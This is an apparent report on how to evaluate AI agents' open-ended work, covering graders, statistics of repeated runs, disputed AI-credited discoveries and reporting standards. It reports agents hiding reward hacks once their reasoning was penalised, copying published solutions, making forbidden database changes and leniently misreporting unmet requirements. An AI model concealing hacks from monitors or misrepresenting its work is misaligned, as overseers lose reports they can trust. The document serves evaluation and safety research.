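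A scanner that looked only for admissions would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. It would also have got the trend wrong, because words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the percentages don't apply to Gemini 4 Argon or to other companies' models.

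Evaluators usually don't know whether a developer's training put similar pressure on a model's reasoning. An admission is therefore good evidence that the model took a shortcut, but failing to mention a shortcut is little evidence that it didn't take one, just as failing to mention a test is little evidence that it didn't notice one. Actions are harder to leave out of a log if the scaffold records them independently. Evaluators can also compare the test files before and after the run, check which websites the agent visited, and run its program on new inputs in an environment that doesn't contain the answer. The last check would have exposed o3's graphics-chip program even if o3 had written nothing about how it worked.

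## Grading work that has no answer key

A log shows how an agent got its result, but evaluators still have to judge whether the result is any good. Without an answer key, they can use an automatic check, a model with a rubric (here, a list of conditions the work must meet), blind peer review, or experts who have worked on the exact question.

| Grader | Most useful when | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
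| Automatic check | Success has an exact definition, such as a faster program | Rewards anything that fits the definition; can break without anyone noticing |
| Model with a rubric | There are many outputs, and experts can state the conditions in advance | Overlooks plausible mistakes; pass rates depend on which model judges |
| Blind peer reviewers | The claim is that the work meets a field's ordinary standards | Inconsistent decisions; developers can hide rejections |
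| Experts on the exact question | One or two outputs need close study | May prefer their own approach; can grade very few cases |

AI-generated research is a good way to compare them, because researchers have graded it in all four ways.

### Automatic checks

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five published conference papers, keeps their data and scoring code, and removes the method each paper proposed. An agent has to devise its own method, and the code measures how well it works, so a persuasive write-up can't raise the score. But this only works for questions that someone has already found a way to score numerically, and the score doesn't show whether the idea behind the method is new.

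Automatic checks can also fail silently. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public ranking in which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. About half of the general agent's attempts ended in a way that never triggered the grader, and the system recorded them as failures. When Liu graded them under the same rule, the gap closed. Liu recommends reporting the share of attempts that the grader scored.

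### Models with a rubric

Without an exact check, evaluators often ask a language model to read the log and decide whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 customer-service episodes that also had an automatic score. The model repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the automatic score only 56.2% of the time. That disagreement alone doesn't show which grader was wrong. But in 11 episodes the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the model passed at least 10 of them. A stronger model passed 6, while a simple program that compared expected changes with recorded ones caught all 11.

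A rubric gives the judging model narrower questions to answer. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a good follow-up must achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their proposals and criteria into task descriptions and rubrics, which the scientists then corrected. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times.

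None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' success conditions, but 4 of the 15 that Astra wrote met at least 90% of them. The pass mark was very strict. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 60 independent conditions would meet all 60 only about 5% of the time.

To validate the judge, Lee and colleagues sent each original paper's author three AI-written follow-ups, in random order and without the agents' names. They split the authors' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each criticism and whether the judge had reached the same conclusion. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

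| What the authors assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge was reliable on the conditions the scientists had written down, but it matched fewer than half of their criticisms about quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same passages highly because they included comparisons with earlier work.

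This validation started from faults that people had found, so it provides little evidence of how often the judge would find fault with good work. To measure that, evaluators would need to include some papers that experts consider good.

Astra was also one of the nine agents, and its papers scored highest. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5. The second judge ranked the agents, grouped by developer, in the same order, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for Astra's lead. But it passed twice as many papers on integrity, the rubric's check that a paper honestly describes the work, so a pass rate from a single judge is hard to interpret.

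Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace 211 numerical claims back to the agents' files. Of the 53 claims without proper support, 47 used a number that was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. These errors are easy to miss because the number is real. A model verifier accepted 19 of the 53. A rule-based program accepted only 7, but it failed to confirm about half of the sound claims. Among claims not used to tune the program, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were sound. Evaluators could therefore accept the claims that both confirm and have a person check the rest.

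Models are getting much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best model's detection rate in policy research rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly eighteen months. But a paper without errors may still not be worth publishing.

### Blind peer review

Blind review tests whether AI-written work can meet the standard applied to people's work. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers by their AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

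The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team had also chosen the three papers by hand from a larger set. It reported the acceptance rates, the selection and the two rejections, but other developers may not be as open. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

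Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The disagreement about which papers to accept was greater than this suggests, because most papers are rejected and the committees can agree on many of those. If each committee accepted 25 of 100 papers and they disagreed on 25, they would have only 12 or 13 acceptances in common, so each would reject about half of the papers the other accepted.

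Reviewers have little time to do better. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

Automating peer review doesn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. It scored 66% on papers from 2025, the same as the human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. But it wrongly accepted 52% of bad papers and wrongly rejected 17% of good ones, while the human reviewers' rates, taking the other committee's decisions as correct, were 17% and 52%. Evaluators who relied on it to certify AI research would pass many weak papers.

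### The second CRUX study

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew each question better than a conference reviewer would, so they ran two shadow evaluations in which the researchers who had written two unpublished papers did the grading.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, on personas, examined whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect when such a model became less accurate on new data, without using the correct answers for those data.

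Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold, with $3,000 of model credit, separate credit for computing hardware, and full web access. It could create helper agents, check its remaining time and money, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without suggesting an approach. Staff intervened to repair a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable final draft.

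The authors rejected both papers. On the conference's six-point scale, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem themselves. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The literature reviews also impressed the authors, who found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

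From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five reasons for the failures:

- Poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The TabPFN agent tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy.
- Uncreative responses to problems. When a reviewer criticised the design of an experiment, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning it.
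- Little backtracking. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- Poor awareness of resources. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. It spent just over a third of its model credit, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%.
- Instruction drift, meaning that the agents gradually stopped following their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

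Each agent also had a helper that reviewed the finished PDF as a conference referee would. Over many rounds of revision, the helpers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the authors later made. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

The internal reviews are only weak evidence that models are better at judging research than at producing it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews were also too mild (mostly "Weak Reject"). They listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, which may have made it harder for the agents to see what needed fixing.

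Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. It found and used a real dataset, where the original agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data, but the team judged that it had made no new contribution. The paper's authors didn't score this run.

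### How much the objections matter

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, made a side comment that may reflect bias, saying that the agent had missed the point of the human team's paper. Africa marked this comment as one to leave out of a formal review. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that others could check them. The AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend and made similar criticisms, which supports the graders' judgment. Bias would matter much more for a borderline paper. Evaluators could then add experts who had no part in the original work and mix the agent's paper with papers written by people.

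Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail or to represent AI research as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues accept this and note that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity.

It is harder to tell whether a better scaffold would have changed the result. Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, told Nature that a more tightly controlled scaffold could easily have fixed some of the problems. Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and was still improving the scaffold (the story appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026)). The OpenClaw fault also forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and 5 in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

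The Codex run makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, because a different model and scaffold failed in similar ways. But the team spent less time refining the Codex set-up, and neither scaffold was designed specifically for research. The study is therefore good evidence of how these models perform in general-purpose scaffolds, but weaker evidence of the best results anyone could have got from them.

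The team's views could also have influenced the study. Some core members are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly into a runaway superintelligence. They disclosed this and recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they say they are interested in adding people who disagree with them to the core team.

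### Later and more favourable results

The CRUX results cover models from mid-2026, and stronger ones followed within months. Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They hadn't been able to test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

*Into the Unknown* included several newer models, which improved most on integrity. All 15 papers by Opus 4.8 failed that part of the rubric, while 4 by Opus 5.5 and 11 by GPT-6 Astra passed. The result for Opus 4.8 doesn't necessarily contradict the CRUX study, which found no significant reward hacking by the same model. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for hidden or misrepresented results, whereas Lee and colleagues also failed papers for smaller mismatches between the text and the code.

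Lee and colleagues read the logs for 64 of the papers and found that agents still checked their own work too leniently in 58 cases. In 34 cases, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of meeting it.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), in which agents chose their own questions, reports a more favourable result. Of its two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon judged all five papers good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder clearly agreed in only 3 of its 10 reviews. Neither judged any paper clearly good enough for a main conference. Without experts' grades for the same papers, it is hard to know which reviewer is more accurate.

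The strongest opposing evidence comes from mathematics, where the four systems in First Proof's second round together solved seven of the ten problems. Those systems were given precise statements to prove, whereas the CRUX agents had to decide what to test and what evidence would be convincing, and they did worst at those decisions.

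## What a few runs can establish

Grading shows whether one piece of work is good, but evaluators usually want to conclude that the model can do this kind of work, and they may have only a handful of runs to go on. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations are easy to dismiss as unscientific because each has a sample size of one. How serious this objection is depends on what evaluators mean by "can".

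### What it means for a model to be able to do something

A single success doesn't establish that a model has a capability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) illustrates this with an imagined program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce the right answer to any question by luck, but it has almost no real abilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰.

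One failure doesn't show that an ability is missing, either. An expert on Chinese vases may misjudge one because the room is dark. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a single test result can't prove that a capacity is present or absent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused the failure.

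Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional account of capability. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, a model can do X if there are background conditions under which, across many examples of X, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the rest of the scaffold.

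Here, saying that a model is "trying" to do X means only that "doing X" predicts its outputs better than rival explanations do. It doesn't require intentions or a will. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by changing the input. The output should change if the change matters to X and stay the same if it doesn't. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct. But it still answers 57 when the user changes 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding.

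Evaluators could use the same idea on the hacking challenge for which GPT-5 downloaded a published solution. If they changed the secret text the agent has to find, an agent that exploited the flaw would report the new text, while one that copied the solution would report the old text. The test is harder to apply to open-ended work, because almost any change to a research question calls for a different paper, and even the same question has no single correct output. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always show whether a model was trying, and that researchers may need to examine its internal workings.

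### One success in ten tries

Suppose evaluators run a model on a task ten times and it succeeds once. Under the conditional account, they first exclude the runs in which the model wasn't trying. If it refused five times, it has one success in five attempts. If they then find in the log that it copied the successful answer, they exclude that run too, leaving no successes in four attempts. Harding and Sharadin recommend setting the test for "trying" in advance and warn that the evidence gets weaker as evaluators exclude more runs.

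One success in five runs isn't reliable by most standards, so it doesn't show that the model can do the task. The model still might be able to, because this account of capability requires only that it succeed reliably under some set of conditions. Running the same set-up another ten times would measure the success rate more precisely, but trying different prompts, tools and budgets is a better way to look for those conditions.

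A model that usually fails at a task can still succeed reliably within a scaffold if a program can recognise a correct answer, as it can with a formal proof. The scaffold can then keep trying until an answer passes. If each try has a 10% chance of success, 44 independent tries give a 99% chance of at least one success. Harding and Sharadin count sampling methods as background conditions, but they think especially complex scaffolding in effect creates a new model. Evaluators should therefore attribute the ability to the model together with its checker and its 44 tries.

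Harding and Sharadin don't give a number for "reliably". They say that the threshold depends on the ability, and that a single situation in which the model produces something harmful, such as hate speech, may be a concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks into those with almost no chance of success, those above a chosen level of reliability, and those in between. A task with a 10% success rate would normally fall in between, where a success may be a lucky guess.

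The account also covers many examples of X, but a probe often tests only one. Repeating the App Store run would show how reliably the agent could publish a breathing-exercise app, but it would be much weaker evidence about an app with payments or user accounts.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Let p be the chance that one run succeeds. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, the chances of at least one success in k runs, and of success in all k, are

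pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 10% of tries has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. A model that succeeds on 90% of tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in five, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. A model can therefore score well on pass@k and still be too unreliable for unsupervised work.

Observed results give only a rough idea of p when there are few of them. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. If every run fails, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

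(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The same reasoning gives a lower bound when every run succeeds, p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Number of runs | If all fail, p is at most | If all succeed, p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

A single failure rules out almost nothing. Even after ten failures, the model might succeed in a quarter of runs. It takes 299 straight failures to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 1%. If each run cost $20,000, as the C compiler did, that would cost about $6 million. Evaluators can therefore rarely afford enough long runs to show that success is unlikely.

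These formulas describe one task with one success rate, so applying them to an average over different tasks can mislead. On the sound half of τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found an average pass^5 of 40%. If every task had the same success rate for every agent, that rate would be about 83%, because 0.83⁵ is roughly 0.4. But agents that always passed 40% of the tasks and never passed the rest would have the same average pass^5, and their success rate on a single run would be only 40%.

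The formulas also fail if runs aren't independent. Suppose one set-up in ten always works on a task and the other nine never do. An evaluator who picks a set-up at random has a 10% chance of success on the first run. Ten runs with that set-up still give a 10% chance of at least one success, not the 65% that independent runs would give, because they all succeed or all fail. Ten failures would then be no more informative than one. A broken tool, a misleading prompt or consistent sandbagging can have this effect.

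Runs can also influence one another. In the AISI incident, some agents found accounts that an earlier agent had left online. The people running the probes also learn between runs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes four mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs to find better solutions, on a new problem every day or two. They improved their prompts as they went, and found that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help. Their later attempts therefore had a better chance of success than their earlier results would suggest.

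### When only successes are published

Suppose 20 teams each give a model the same hard task, each has a 10% chance of success, and only successful teams publish. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. On average, two teams would succeed. Readers would then see two successes and no failures, just as they would if only two teams had tried and the model always succeeded.

A genuine success shows that success was possible even if many failures went unpublished, but without those failures readers can't estimate the success rate. The four mathematicians avoided this problem by reporting all 67 problems they tried, including the 23 on which they got small improvements. If they had reported only the 23, readers couldn't have known whether AlphaEvolve helped with a third of the problems or nearly all of them.

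Selective publication is more damaging when graders make mistakes. If a model can't do a task, but each of 20 teams has a 2% chance of mistaking a shortcut for a success, there is a 33% chance that at least one team makes that mistake. When teams publish only apparent successes, readers see the false success and none of the failures. A surprising success therefore needs closer checking when many teams are trying than when it comes from a team that announced its only attempt beforehand.

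A single company can create the same effect by trying many prompts, models or tasks, so readers need the number of attempts to judge how often the model succeeds.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

For the claim that a model can do a task at least occasionally, one success is usually much stronger evidence than one failure. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. With the ability, it would succeed in 30% of runs. Without it, it would appear to succeed in 1%, through a leaked answer or an unnoticed shortcut. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability becomes

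after one success: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 97%

after one failure: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) ≈ 41%.

The success nearly settles the question, while the failure is only weak evidence. These numbers are invented, but varying them shows what weakens each kind of evidence.

Contamination makes a success weaker evidence of ability. If the answer is online and a model without the ability would appear to succeed in 10% of runs, one success raises the probability that the tested model has it only to 75%. Checking the log for shortcuts lowers that false-success rate.

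A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability when elicitation is poor. If a bad scaffold cuts an able model's success rate from 30% to 5%, one failure lowers the probability that the model is able only from 50% to about 49%. When tools are faulty or missing, a failure is mostly evidence about the tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

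Human help also weakens the evidence from a success, because the work may be genuine but not the model's alone. Papailiopoulos gave a hint about bytes, for example, so the success is evidence only of what the agent can do with an expert's help, and more runs with the same hint would not change that.

The asymmetry reverses for claims about reliability. One failure disproves the claim that an agent never fails, while one success barely supports it. A failure is also strong evidence against an ability if a model with that ability would nearly always succeed. If a model usually finishes a task under good conditions but then fails under the same conditions, evaluators have good reason to look for something that has changed.

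### Two disputed discoveries

Two scientific results announced in September 2026 led to arguments about how much credit the AI deserved. In both cases, whether the result is correct is a separate question from whether the model found it unaided.

The first result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A famous problem, with a $1 million prize, is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI then spent 17 hours producing and verifying a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The outcome of that check doesn't depend on what help the agents had.

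The dispute is about that help. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using a similar approach on the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity. They had put drafts of their work into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster wrote that almost nobody else he knew of was working on this approach, so the word "forced" in OpenAI's result was "a bright red flag". He asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He has called for an independent investigation, but says he isn't accusing anyone and doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

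OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company said, more firmly, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include 15 August, when the pair obtained their Euler result. Both statements can be true if any contribution came from older data.

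OpenAI also argues that the proofs differ significantly. Its agents solved the Euler problem without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge solved it with one. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as writing that "the approaches appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes this.

The word "forced" is weaker evidence of copying than Buckmaster suggests. The official problem comes in four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents. The underlying strategy was also public. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites closely related work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The agents could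 have found the strategy in the stored copy of the internet they could read. The private drafts may still have had some influence, but the proof can be explained without them.

Even if no private data played a part, the agents had help. By OpenAI's account, staff started the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on, and the group that found the proof received this guidance. OpenAI describes its staff as directing the search rather than supplying steps of the proof, but directing a search is still a real contribution, as is a rumour that a problem can be solved. OpenAI doesn't say when it first understood the rumour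 to be about Navier–Stokes.

The result therefore shows that a very large system of agents, with published mathematics to build on and experts deciding where to concentrate, could solve a problem that had been open for decades. It doesn't show that the model would have solved it from the problem statement alone, or how often it would succeed on similar problems. The 10,000 agents exchanged messages, so they count as one large attempt, not 10,000 independent ones. OpenAI reported that it tried all the open prize problems and a few others, and that about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens went to Navier–Stokes. It announced no solutions to the other prize problems, but this is weak evidence that they were out of reach, because staff had moved agents away from them. Few outsiders could repeat the attempt, since OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million.

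The second dispute concerns CRISPR, a family of bacterial defence systems that scientists have adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

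Anthropic had already said that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, the Copenhagen work didn't reach the agents in either of the two most obvious ways. Mestre's preferred explanation remains possible. A biologist who tells agents which enzyme families to examine may have done the hardest part of the search without seeing anyone else's data. Only a record of the instructions could show whether that happened.

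It is also less certain that this result is correct than that the proof is, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system did. No program can check a biological function the way Lean checks a proof, so checking it requires laboratory work. Mestre's objection makes the finding more credible. If another group had separately reached the same conclusion, the discovery is less original, but the system is also less likely to be an error in the agents' analysis.

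### Judging models by human standards

People often assume that a model that succeeds at a task has whatever abilities a person would need to do it. A mathematician who had proved the Navier–Stokes result could probably explain which steps were essential and adapt them to a related problem. A model's proof is weaker evidence that it can do these things, because the abilities may not go together in a model as they do in people. Harding and Sharadin give the early example of BERT, a 2018 language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from three simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave wrong answers.

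Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think researchers watch for this error, anthropomorphic bias, much more than for its opposite, anthropocentric bias. Anthropocentric bias means holding models to human standards without good reason, and they describe two forms of it.

Evaluators can mistake a failure caused by a test's other demands for a missing ability. For example, a researcher can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. Models often score higher with the second method, because answering a question about grammar is a different skill from following its rules. Comparisons with people can be unfair in a similar way. In one study of complicated nested sentences, people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice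 and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

It isn't always clear which of a task's demands are separate from the ability being tested. Some language models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Both explanations fit the low scores. It is better to test the model with such a tool than to argue about how to define the ability, although success would then show what the model can do with the tool. Without a test of this kind, a defender could attribute any failure to some extra demand.

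The second form is to dismiss a success because the model's method isn't human. The relevant test is whether the method works on new cases. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of addition. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on sums outside the table, but a model that had learned a general method could, even if no person adds that way.

People may also expect fewer mistakes from models than from one another, for example by demanding near-perfect accuracy from a model while ignoring the errors people make on the same task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this habit, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". In the second CRUX study, two papers were rejected, but leading conferences reject most papers by people, so rejection alone wouldn't show that the agents were worse than human researchers.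 The very low scores and the reviewers' specific criticisms are much better evidence.

The same standard applies to the Navier–Stokes proof. The system's method doesn't count against its ability to prove hard theorems, even though no mathematician works by exchanging 2.7 million messages with thousands of colleagues in four days. A better reason for caution is that the system relied on a published strategy, and many open problems have no such strategy to complete.

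## Reporting a probe and checking its results

Readers can use a result only if they can see how the evaluators got it. In February 2026, for example, an OpenAI employee had GPT-5.3 Codex work on a design tool for 25 hours, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code. Kapoor and colleagues note that the published account described impressive planning and checking but didn't substantively analyze what the finished tool could do. The account is therefore much stronger evidence that the agent could keep working for a day than that it could build a good design tool.

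### What to report

Each item below helps readers catch a particular mistake.

| What to report | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the decision it should inform | Reading a best-case result as a forecast of ordinary use |
| Exact model version, dates, reasoning effort and other settings | Crediting one model with another's result |
| All prompts and standing instructions | Overlooking a hint that solved part of the task |
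| Scaffold, tools and internet access | Crediting the model with what a tool or website supplied |
| Budget allowed and budget spent, by stage | Mistaking a lack of money for a lack of ability |
| All attempts, including dry runs and abandoned runs | Mistaking one lucky success for a reliable skill |
| Every human intervention, with its cause | Crediting the agent with a person's idea |
| Grading method, and what the graders knew | Accepting a shortcut, or a verdict from a lenient or biased grader |
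| Known faults and uncertainty | Treating a broken test or a chance difference as a finding |
| The evaluators' interests | Missing a reason why they might prefer one result |

Evaluators are probably most tempted to shorten the list of attempts. Readers also need the record of changes that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep while improving a test. Without it, readers can't tell whether the tenth prompt worked because it was better or because it was the tenth try. If the evaluators preregistered a plan, readers can also compare the report with it.

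Competing interests can be easy to miss because they don't always involve money. Kapoor and colleagues list three funders for their App Store run. They also thank Nicholas Carlini, who works at Anthropic, for feedback on the task and the agent's set-up, and the agent ran on an Anthropic model. His feedback hardly weakens the main result, because Apple decided whether to publish the app. It would matter more if he had helped to grade the result.

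The claim itself should also state the main conditions, because many people will read nothing else. "AI agents can publish iPhone apps" is too broad for one run. A better version is: "In one full run after two dry runs, Claude Opus 4.6 published a simple app for about $1,000, with five human interventions, one of them caused by its own mistake."

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. For a model that answers 87 correctly, it runs from about 79% to 92%, so the scores alone give little reason to think the second model is better. A single run doesn't give a useful interval, so evaluators with one success should report "1 of 1" rather than "100%", which looks like a measured rate.

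### Standards written for other tests

The main government guides don't cover open-world evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US centre CAISI released for comment in January 2026. The draft's three parts deal with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to agents as well as language models, but only on automated benchmarks. It is voluntary, and CAISI expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The international network's guide builds on this draft.

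ISED's broader advice is that every evaluator should report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The amount of detail should depend on the system's risk and likely impact.

The template in *Audit Cards* (2025) requires evaluators to report justifications, limitations and assumptions as well as facts. Evaluators who set a $1,000 budget, for example, might explain that they chose it because a spammer could afford it, that a longer task might need more, and that they assumed prices would stay the same. In *Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition's collection of records about how people have tested AI models, every absent field counts as "a claim not made". If a probe report doesn't mention human help, readers can likewise treat the question as unanswered rather than assume there was none.

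Not all readers will be specialists. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results are increasingly used in third-party certification, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. An insurer may never open a log, which is another reason to state the probe's conditions in the claim itself.

The European Union has gone further than giving advice. According to the international network, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate three properties:

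- Internal validity: the result reflects the ability under test and not a fault or a shortcut.
- External validity: the result carries over to conditions outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people can obtain the same result by the same method.

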